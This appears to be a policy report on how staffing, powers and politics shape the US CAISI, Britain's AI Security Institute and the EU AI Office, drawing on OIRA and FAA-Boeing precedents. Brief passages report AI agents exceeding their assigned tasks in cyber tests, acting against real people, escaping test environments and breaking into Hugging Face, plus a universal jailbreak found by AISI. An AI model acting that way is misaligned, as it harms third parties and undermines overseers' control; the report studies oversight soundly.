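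McCarty began with the financial crisis of 2007. Some reformers wanted to break up large banks, and their opponents wanted the government to leave the structure of finance alone. The Dodd-Frank reforms took a middle course, keeping the basic structure but giving regulators more capacity and powers. Most proposals for AI evaluators take a similar course. But regulators in complex fields come to rely on the industry's expertise, which tilts their decisions towards the industry's interests, as Carpenter and Moss (2014) summarize McCarty's argument in *New Conceptions of Capture*. The Tobin Project, the research organization behind the book containing McCarty's chapter, calls this "capture through complexity". An official who has learned about a technology mainly from the companies that make it may sincerely come to share their view of which risks matter.

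McCarty developed the idea further in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), a formal model in which an agency can learn about its field only by watching how a firm regulates itself. The outcome favors the firm more as the field becomes more complex. When the agency and the firm want different things, the firm invests less in regulating itself, for fear that the agency will use the results against it. An AI developer might do less safety research if it expected that research to become evidence for delaying its models.

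The assumption that an agency can learn only through the firm is too strong for AI. AISI and CAISI have found flaws by running their own tests, a source of knowledge that McCarty's regulator lacks. They still depend on the companies for access, and they know less independently about the companies' internal conduct than about their models. McCarty's work therefore gives governments a reason to have some evaluators who run tests and do original research, even when reviewing the developer's evidence would take fewer people. It also suggests that hiring hundreds of reviewers who rely on the same company documents would do little to correct the bias.

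### Understaffing and delay

The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that reviews other agencies' rules, is one of the best-studied small overseers. Since 1981, most federal agencies have had to submit their rules to OIRA before publishing them (Stuessy 2025). The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulators' Budget Report* found that OIRA's staff had shrunk since 1981 while the agencies it reviews had gained staff and money.

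People disagree about whether this is a problem. Roll Call's *More Resources for Regulatory Review Would Benefit Consumers* (2013), a commentary in favor of a larger OIRA, cites a presidential jobs council that wanted enough staff for "meaningful review". It also quotes a critic, Rena Steinzor, who thought the agencies themselves were underfunded and OIRA was a source of political interference.

In *Organizational Capacity, Regulatory Review, and the Limits of Political Control*, Bolton, Potter and Thrower (2016) analyzed more than 22,000 rules that OIRA had reviewed. Political factors affected how long reviews lasted, but reviews also took longer when the office was understaffed and overworked. Low capacity also made it harder for the president to speed up his highest-priority rules. The study is good evidence that understaffing slows an overseer down. However, it measured the length of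 reviews, and a longer review could be more careful or could just have spent more time in a queue.

In *Presidential Control and Administrative Capacity*, Bednar (2025) found that federal agencies with less expertise and experience were less likely to finish their rules, even after he accounted for the president's priorities and control over the agency. He combined a survey of federal executives with over 115 million personnel records and more than 5,000 rulemakings from three presidencies. Bednar concluded that control can't substitute for capacity, and that tighter control may make it harder to hire experts. Both conclusions are reasons for concern about CAISSI, whose officials now report informally to a White House office.

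OIRA's shortage of staff delays rules because agencies have to wait for its review. AI developers in Britain and the United States don't have to wait for government evaluators, and even the proposal for mandatory CAISI testing would let them go ahead after a deadline. A shortage of evaluators would therefore lead to rushed tests or untested models. OIRA can staff for an average week and let rules queue in the busy ones, but an evaluator that can't hold up a release needs enough people for the weeks when several companies have models ready at once.

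## The American and British testing centers

The American and British centers both date from November 2023, and neither can compel a developer to do anything. They have tested some of the same models. AISI, the British center, has published more results and has more influence over its own government. Its budget and staff, which are several times the American center's, may be part of the reason, but in 2026 the American center also lost two directors and its permission to publish.

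### Origins and methods

The American center began as the AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up after a directive from President Biden. His 2023 order on AI also required companies to share safety data on advanced systems with the federal government. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), President Trump repealed that order within hours of taking office in 2025. The center has relied on voluntary agreements ever since.

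Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The new name dropped the word "safety", but FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found the center's main role more or less unchanged. It still tested models and served as the industry's main contact in government. Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and to oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Opposing such regulation could be awkward for an agency that may have to report that an American model is dangerous.

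The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes a good deal of research alongside its tests of new models. One recent study on its website found that leading open models, which anyone can download, were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Another study, on how AI models persuade people, appeared in the journal *Science*.

The institute also gives away Inspect, the software it uses to run tests. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States. Smaller teams can therefore skip some of the engineering that AISI has already paid for.

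CAISI used to publish reports too. Senator Ted Budd (2026) cited two of them, from September 2025 and May 2026, in a letter to two White House officials. Both were about models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The public seems to have learned about the center's tests of American models mainly from the models' developers.

### GPT-5.5 in both centers

The closest thing to a controlled comparison of the two centers is their testing of GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, before its release in spring 2026. OpenAI described the results in the model's system card, its report on the model's tests and safeguards. Each center received one version close to the planned launch model and another that was less likely to refuse cybersecurity requests, so the models they received don't explain the differences in what they reported.

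| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Cybersecurity and biology | Cybersecurity and safeguards |
| Cyber tests | Hacking puzzles, a benchmark for finding software flaws, probing by experts | Short hacking tasks at several levels of difficulty, long attacks on simulated networks |
| Cyber results that OpenAI reported | GPT-5.5 beat earlier GPT models on the puzzles and the benchmark; experts saw a marginal gain over GPT-5.3-Codex | Scores with margins of error, the number of completed attacks, comparisons with earlier models |

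On AISI's hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% at least once in five attempts, with a margin of error of 12.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, with a margin of 19.8 points. These figures are consistent with a set of 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. The two ranges overlap because the set is small, and AISI acknowledged that GPT-5.5's overall lead was within the margin of error. Halving the margin would take about four times as many tasks, or 84, and skilled people would have to write them, so more staff would directly improve the evidence.

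AISI's longest test of this kind was an attack on a simulated corporate network. The model had to complete 32 steps in sequence, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in one of 10 attempts, and the best result on record for any model was three of 10. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex never completed it.

AISI concluded that GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly protected company networks without human help, once it had access to them. But the simulation lacked many defenses that real networks have. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* mentions that it had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alerts. GPT-5.5 also failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, as had every other model that tried it.

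Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can complete the attack, but not to rank one model above another. A model with a 20% chance of success per attempt would succeed at most once in 10 attempts about 38% of the time, and at least three times about 32% of the time, so the scores of one and three could easily come from equally capable models.

More attempts would mostly require computing power rather than staff. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text a model reads and writes) for each attempt at the network, and performance was still improving at that limit. An attacker with a larger budget might do better than the test suggests. AISI's money may have mattered as much as the size of its team on this test.

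CAISI's cyber results take up only a few sentences, with no scores. OpenAI wrote the summary, though, and CAISI may have given the company much more detail in private. OpenAI also didn't state how long each center had for its cyber tests, so AISI may have had more time. The card is good evidence that AISI's work was more visible to the public, but it is weak evidence that the work was better.

Neither center's results seem to have determined how OpenAI classified GPT-5.5. The company placed the model below "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk, mainly because it had struggled to find and exploit new flaws in well-defended software during OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI had also run 15 simulated attacks, of which GPT-5.5 passed 14, and had obtained results from Irregular, a private testing company. The government tests independently checked a judgment that OpenAI could have reached without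 them.

### Who found the vulnerabilities

Transformer reported that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had.

AISI had a large part in testing GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on the institute's tests of the model's alignment, of how well people can monitor its reasoning, and of its safeguards. CAISI doesn't appear in the table of contents, but it may still have taken part, because the table omits the lowest level of heading, where the GPT-5.5 card described CAISI's work.

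The claim about Mythos and Fable is based on Transformer's own count. In the summary of the card for those models, Anthropic credited METR, a private testing organization, with an outside check on the models' ability to automate AI research. A few weeks later, in its card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic named AISI as the outside tester of the model's performance on simulated networks.

Even if Transformer counted correctly, the two centers may have been doing different jobs. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI worked with AISI on safeguards and with CAISI on abilities in biology and cybersecurity. AISI was therefore likelier to report vulnerabilities, since measuring abilities mostly produces scores. AISI found a "universal jailbreak" for GPT-5.5, a method that overcame its safeguards on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI supplied. When CAISI looked for flaws in ChatGPT Agent in 2025, it found some too.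 The centers have agreed to share research and testing, so they may have divided the work on purpose.

Better evidence of AISI's usefulness is that developers act on its findings. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies had addressed many of the vulnerabilities AISI found before releasing their models. He didn't say how many there were or how serious they were. Some might have been easy for the companies to find themselves.

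### How the White House sidelined the American center

Chris Fall took over as director in April 2026, when the White House removed Collin Burns after four days in the job. At about the same time, CNA reported, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the center. White House influence over the center therefore began well before the staff moves reported in October.

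In May, CAISI announced that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. White House officials told it to take the announcement down. On June 2, Trump signed an order directing the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The NSA director would decide when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

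About a week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that Cairncross and other officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government implemented the order (the article also ran in Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Some officials were unhappy because they thought the new group would repeat work CAISI was doing. The center continued to test models for use inside the government.

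Some secrecy is defensible, since a detailed report on how a model hacks into networks could help an attacker. Budd accepted that the NSA's expertise was critical and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. But he asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, partly because its reports had warned American businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. Protecting dangerous details did not require halting every assessment.

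The center's lack of influence was clearest when the administration restricted American models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reports that in June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. CAISI, which is part of that department, seems to have tested the technology only days before Anthropic took it offline. Yet Transformer concluded that the tests had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. CAISI also had only a peripheral role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

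The American government was able to restrict a model, even though CAISI could not. The center had good technical staff and access to the models, but no law required decision-makers to consult it. More testers might have given the decision-makers better information, but would not have made them use it.

Fall resigned in July after three months. He was the third head of the center to leave in about a year. The Commerce Department said it might name a permanent successor within weeks, but in November the center still had only an acting director, who was also running NIST.

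CAISI is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, because the government adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* dates the new term to an executive order of September 29. According to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*, Trump told the executive branch to use it in official documents.

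In October, three senior CAISSI officials were reported to be moving to the White House, where they would answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department and wanted the center's leaders closer to where the administration made its AI decisions. The following month, two former officials, speaking anonymously, told ABC News that officials were reporting informally to a White House office.

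Some people think the arrangement could help CAISSI by giving it more prominence and perhaps more money. That is plausible after the events of June, because evaluators who work near the decision-makers are harder to leave out. But those decision-makers could also suppress findings they disliked, and outsiders can't tell whether that has happened while the center publishes nothing.

OpenAI has been one of the center's main defenders. In June, its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, praised the center's testing as sophisticated. The company may value a skilled tester, and it may also prefer a small voluntary body to security agencies that could slow its releases. Its support is useful to the center in a budget dispute, but could make the center reluctant to criticize a company it tests.

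### Britain's dependence on access

AISI can lose access to a model without losing any staff. In September 2026, its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had not given the institute Claude Mythos 5.1. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes Anthropic as explaining that only certain American organizations had access. De Zoete also said that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, another leading model, before its release.

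Later that month, Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Kelly (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute.

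An American official described the review as existing policy for every new frontier model. AISI's early access to Astra is hard to reconcile with that description unless the Americans had already finished reviewing the model.

The restriction ended 17 days after it was first reported. On October 12, Narayan announced that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* cites a report that he had lobbied for the change. He warned in The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

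If the policy returned, the larger British team might have to wait for the smaller American one. CAISI and the security agencies would review each model first, so a shortage of reviewers there would also delay AISI. Hiring more staff at AISI would not get Britain the models any earlier.

The institute has also had to stop some tests because of its own mistakes. In August, it reported that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had acted against real people, well beyond their assigned task. The agents had internet access because the test was meant to give them an attacker's tools. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened control of that access, begun monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered their design. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced at the start of October that the institute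 could resume most of this work.

Several AISI teams worked on the changes, with help from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. A body of 30 people would have found it harder to spare anyone. Live monitoring will also need staff time, so each dangerous test probably now requires more people.

Testing before release can also miss the harm that the public later cares about. In the House of Commons in May 2026, the Labour MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out that AISI's work had not prevented Grok, xAI's chatbot, from producing more than three million sexualized images. She asked whether Britain should review its voluntary approach. According to Westminster Brief's transcript, Narayan replied that a number of those instances were illegal under existing law, that the government would enforce the law robustly, and that it was still discussing further policy.

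Dodds was right that voluntary testing had not protected the people in the images. But she didn't claim that AISI had tested Grok's image generator and missed the problem. The institute works mainly on dangers such as cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a larger AISI with the same priorities might not have looked for sexualized images. Even if it had found them, it couldn't have made xAI change the product. Narayan's reply relied on punishing the harm afterward, which doesn't answer Dodds's point about preventing it.

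The AI Security Institute (AISI) hasn't asked for the power to impose requirements. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposes working with developers on good practice that could later become formal standards. The government, however, plans to amend a cybersecurity bill to cover the reporting of serious AI incidents and near misses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*. The details remain unsettled, but such reports could reveal conduct inside a company that no test of a finished model would show.

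### How much size explains

Some of AISI's advantages probably come from its size. It tested three aspects of GPT-5.6 while publishing research and maintaining software that other evaluators use. A team of about 30 that also had to assess Chinese models would struggle to do all of that. AISI can also give experts time to attack safeguards by hand, which is slow work that computing power can't fully replace.

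But each center's results also changed sharply in 2026 for reasons other than its staffing. CAISI stopped publishing in June because White House officials told it to. AISI lost access to some models in September because of decisions in the United States, and regained it after negotiations between governments. A team twice as large would have faced the same restrictions in both cases. These cases show that a government can waste a capable team, but not that size is unimportant.

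Success may also make a center larger. A center that finds serious flaws and gets early access to models will have an easier time recruiting researchers and arguing for more money. AISI could be large partly because it was successful. CAISI's difficulties may similarly have made it smaller. ABC News reported departures but did not give a number.

Political independence doesn't easily explain the difference, because neither center is formally independent. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency, became AISI's interim director. De Zoete had the job by the following September, so AISI has also had changes of leadership. Its closeness to government seems to have helped it, because ministers wanted its advice and let it publish. CAISI's staff are now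 moving closer to an administration that hasn't consistently wanted their advice or let them publish.

Because AISI is British, the White House can't dismiss its director, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain's position outside the two AI superpowers makes the institute a natural "honest broker". But the leading Western developers are American, so Washington can restrict what AISI can test. CAISI doesn't depend on a foreign government for access, but it is much more exposed to American politics, including the administration's dispute with Anthropic.

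Secrecy makes the centers harder to compare after June. CAISI kept testing and coordinating with other agencies, and some of its findings may have influenced classified decisions. A comparison of published results from that period would partly reflect what each government allowed its staff to reveal.

To test the effect of staffing, researchers could give teams of different sizes the same model, access and number of days, then count the serious flaws each team found. This would measure the value of extra staff better than any comparison between Britain and the United States. Nobody appears to have tried it, though AISI could do so fairly easily by splitting its own evaluators into a group of five and a group of 15 for a single model.

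### Writing the center into law

As of July 2026, no statute set out CAISI's responsibilities, so an administration could change them or close the center without asking Congress. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which the House Science Committee considered in late June, would write the center's existing role into law and modestly increase its budget. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that the center could then do similar work, a little better and a little more of it.

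A legal foundation would make the center harder to abolish and might reassure recruits who worry that their jobs will disappear. But a law that only listed the center's current duties would not prevent much of what happened in 2026. The White House could still push out a director, and the Commerce Department could still restrict a model without consulting its own testers. The law could address those events more directly by adding two duties. CAISSI would have to publish at least a summary of each assessment. Officials would have to obtain the center's assessment before restricting or approving a model, and explain any decision that went against it.

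The same bill would also commission a study of moving the center out of NIST. The Great American AI Act, a separate draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would move it elsewhere in the Commerce Department and have it oversee licensed private auditors.

Some lawmakers have discussed moving CAISI from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, State or War. They worry that Commerce's mission of promoting economic growth could conflict with the center's safety work. The Department of Energy already has national security resources and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so a move there might give the evaluators more resources. It could also make their findings harder to publish. As a civilian agency, CAISI could share its results with outside researchers, and analysts told the Wall Street Journal that this was unlikely to continue if security agencies took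 more control.

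## The European AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive branch, can force developers to answer questions about their models, demand access to those models, and fine companies that break the rules. AISI and CAISI have none of these powers. The Commission relies on its AI Office to use them, and only about 70 people there work on safety or compliance. The Office is part of the Commission rather than an independent agency, so the Commission formally makes the biggest decisions, including whether to impose a fine.

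The EU's AI Act has placed duties on developers since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2, 2026. Enforcement starts a year later for models that were on the market before August 2025, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. This delay probably matters little for the most capable models, because developers release new ones so often.

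### The powers, step by step

Enforcement usually starts with a request for information. Article 91, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024), lets the Commission ask developers for the documents they must keep and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. The Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission can send a second request to a company that doesn't answer, which risks a fine if it ignores that one too.

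Sending a request takes little work, but it is harder to know what to ask and to notice what is missing from the reply, such as results from tests with the safeguards removed.

Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the documents don't settle the matter or if it wants to investigate a large-scale risk. It can require access through an API (a connection that lets software send the model prompts) or by other means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules* reports that a draft of the detailed rules also listed model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and the infrastructure that hosts the model. The final rules took effect on August 10.

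Evaluation probably creates more technical work than any of the Office's other powers, since its staff have to do the same kind of testing as AISI's and keep the models secure. The Commission is building its own secure environments for this testing, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). A right of access would have helped AISI in September, when it couldn't get some models. But the AI Act doesn't require developers to get the Office's approval before a release, so the Office may often be testing models that the public is already using.

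Article 93 lets the Commission order a developer to comply with its duties or reduce a risk. In the most serious cases, the Commission can restrict a model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It can also make commitments offered by a developer legally binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this arrangement to EU competition law, where companies often settle a case by promising to change their behavior. Engineers have to judge whether a proposed fix would work, and somebody then has to check that the company carries it out.

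The last power is to impose fines. Under Article 101, the maximum is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph calculates that the maximum fine for Alphabet, Google's parent company, would be more than €9 billion.

The Office needs lawyers as well as engineers because its findings can lead to fines. Article 101 requires the Commission to send the company its preliminary findings and hear its response, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. AISI can report that a model might be able to attack a small company's network and leave readers to draw their own conclusions, but a finding that supports a fine has to withstand criticism from a developer with far more experts than the Office has.

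The size of the maximum fine could still make up for a shortage of staff. If Alphabet thought a violation carried even a 1% chance of a €9 billion fine, the expected cost would be €90 million. But fines must be proportionate, so a first fine would probably be much smaller. And companies will take the threat seriously only if they think the Office has enough people to build a case and defend it in court.

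### How the Code of Practice moves work to developers

Article 55 requires developers of the most advanced models to test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they are doing this by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The companies produce the safety documentation that the Office reviews.

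A common code reduces the testing the Office has to do itself and makes developers' documents easier to compare. If four developers describe how they tested whether their models could help with biological weapons and a fifth doesn't, a reviewer can see the gap without running any tests.

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the code. Elon Musk's AI company signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta didn't sign. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the law. According to Christoph, the Commission has told them to expect more requests for information and to provide more detail, while signatories will receive more trust. This gives companies a reason to sign, but each company that refuses takes up more of the Office's time.

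The code's main weakness is that the Office mostly learns what companies choose to write down. In November, several civil society groups, including The Future Society and Pour Demain, complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They wanted the EU to be able to verify claims about test results and the computing power used in training (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

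A developer can also submit inaccurate documents in good faith. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July first escaped their test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. If OpenAI had described that environment to the Office a week earlier, the company would probably have called it secure. A reviewer might have questioned the design, but finding the flaw would have taken someone with the skill and access to attack the environment.

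### How many people do this work

The published staff counts look inconsistent, partly because some cover one unit and others cover two.

| Source of the count (2026) | Whole Office | Safety unit | Compliance unit | Both units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virkkunen's reply to a member of the European Parliament, June | Over 140 | Over 40 | – | – |
| Stan, July 28 | – | 36 | – | – |
| Commission official quoted by Soares, July 30 | 145 | 38 | 34 | 72 |
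| Politis, around the start of enforcement | – | – | – | 71 |

The official's figures for the two units add up to 72, one more than the total in Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). The reply that Pisonero Hernández reported is harder to reconcile with that total. If the safety unit had at least 41 people and the two units together had 71, the compliance unit could have had no more than 30. A few people may have left the safety unit between June and July, or Virkkunen may have included temporary staff. The figure of 36 in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) is close enough to 38 that similar reasons could explain the gap.

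The number 38 has caused some confusion. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the Office was adding 38 people who would begin monitoring AI companies. Soares gives 38 as both the size of the existing safety team and the number of extra employees the Commission had proposed. Those new posts depended on the EU's 2027 budget, so the recruits could not have been working when enforcement began.

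Politis reported that the Commission had advertised contract positions in both units and expected about 40 to become available during 2027. These are probably the same posts, with the number rounded up. If the Commission fills them all and nobody leaves, the two units will have about 110 people. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, called for more than 200 in an article for European Business Review. Pour Demain recommends at least 160 by 2030.

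Some of the current 70 or so staff also have work unrelated to dangerous capabilities. The Office enforces the Act's rules on chatbots and deepfakes when one company makes both the product and the underlying model. It also follows up complaints from the public and confidential reports from people who work with AI companies, which it receives through tools listed in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

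On December 2, a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent added to the Office's workload. The Office shares enforcement with national authorities, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

### Difficulty hiring

Recruitment has been slow even when the Office has had posts to fill. In autumn 2025 it had more than 125 staff and planned to hire another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. Those hires would have brought the total to at least 160, but the Office had 145 staff in July 2026.

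In 2025 the Office also lacked a head for its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Applications for the adviser's job closed in December 2024, but the Commission didn't announce that it had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, until July 2026. Abate specializes in verifying and controlling AI systems, and his job includes supporting model testing.

Pay is one obstacle to hiring. Transformer found advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. The Commission's rigid pay scales leave little room to offer more to the hardest people to recruit. Hiring also takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait.

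The Office can hire only EU citizens, and it faces political pressure to balance nationalities. Siddhi Pal, a researcher at the think tank Interface, told Transformer that Europe has few of the experts the Office needs and that many prefer to work in the United States or in cities such as London and Paris. A larger budget wouldn't remove the citizenship rule or the need to live in Brussels.

AISI, which has no such citizenship rule for many of its technical jobs, has grown faster. In August 2025 it employed about 250 people, more than the whole AI Office, and about 90 of them were technical staff. At least two people left the Office for AISI that year. The Office has still attracted some strong candidates, including recruits from Google, Oxford and AISI.

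### Borrowing expertise from outside

The European Commission has a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to advise the AI Office and national authorities. According to the Commission, they serve renewable two-year terms and advise on how to evaluate models and which ones pose the greatest risks. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a developer, and it can issue an alert about a serious risk, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate a model.

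The panel partly gets around the citizenship rule. Its members include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and researchers from the United States, Britain, Australia and China. The rule would prevent the Office from hiring most of them even if it could afford to.

But the panel adds much more expertise than labor, since its members all have other jobs, mostly in academia. If each of them gave the Office two days a month, the panel would contribute 120 days a month, about as much as six full-time employees. Members would be more useful for telling the Office what to look for than for reading hundreds of pages of company documents.

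For longer jobs, the Commission can appoint independent experts under Article 92, from the panel or elsewhere. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess the most advanced models. Office staff would also have to define the task, arrange access and judge whether the results were sound enough to use against a company. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, provides some further help, and Anthropic has offered ENISA access to its Mythos model.

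### The first requests

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers took effect. Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the requests were titled "Simple request for information" and that developers of the most advanced models received extra questions about Article 55.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor a model after release. Most of these questions are about a company's conduct, which AISI and CAISI can't investigate unless the company cooperates. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

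OpenAI and Anthropic soon faced more detailed questions about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organizations' systems during tests. Both companies had voluntarily provided documents, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). This is modest evidence that the Office's staff can recognize an inadequate answer. In November, the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

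On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected the Commission to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Any case will face a legal problem that more evaluators couldn't solve. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers the incidents. A Commission official argued that the Act applies once a model escapes its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. If the courts rejected this argument, the Office could have little power over some of developers' most dangerous work.

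So far, the Office has shown that a small team can question many companies quickly. Nobody can yet tell whether the Office can analyze the answers, test a leading model or win a case. The absence of fines after four months is weak evidence of understaffing. Christoph points out that when the Commission began enforcing its rules for large online platforms in 2023, it opened a case against X within months but imposed no fines in the first year, even with a larger and more experienced team.

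Politics could also slow the Office down. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation. The Commission might therefore hesitate to fine OpenAI or Anthropic even if its staff had built a strong case. An evaluation under Article 92 would show more clearly than a fine whether the Office has enough staff, because its safety unit would have to produce its own evidence while still reviewing everyone else's.

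## The Federal Aviation Administration and Boeing

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify the design of a new American airliner before it can enter service in the United States. But Boeing's own employees do most of the checking that leads to certification, under the supervision of a small FAA office. The American and British AI testing centers and the EU's AI Office have no power over a model's release equivalent to FAA certification.

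The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software that the FAA's engineers had never fully understood pushed the plane's nose down. A shortage of FAA staff was probably one reason they didn't fully understand it, but some of the other reasons would have remained even with many more staff.

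### How delegation works

Federal law allows the FAA to authorize qualified people outside government to do certification work on its behalf. The agency has relied on such people for more than 50 years, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Under the current program, which took full effect in 2009, the FAA delegates this authority to a company, and a unit inside the company inspects and tests designs and decides whether they meet FAA rules. The FAA should review the riskiest parts of the unit's work before it issues a certificate.

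Unlike private auditors, who work for a separate firm, these delegates are Boeing employees. They have to represent the government in disagreements with their own employer.

The FAA intended to delegate routine, low-risk work and keep anything new or critical to safety, but in practice it delegates nearly everything. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft.

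In 2013, the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before certification, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%, leaving 12 for its own staff. The House committee took these counts from a timeline by the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), the Transportation Department's internal watchdog. The final share was high but doesn't look unusual for the industry.

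*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) gives the best count of the people on each side. It found that the FAA's Boeing office had 45 staff, while Boeing's delegated organization had about 1,500. The report came from the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities that the FAA had asked to examine how the plane's flight controls passed certification.

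| FAA staff counted | Number | Boeing delegated staff for each |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the Boeing office | 45 | 1,500 ÷ 45 = 33 |
| Engineers only | 24 | 1,500 ÷ 24 = 63 |

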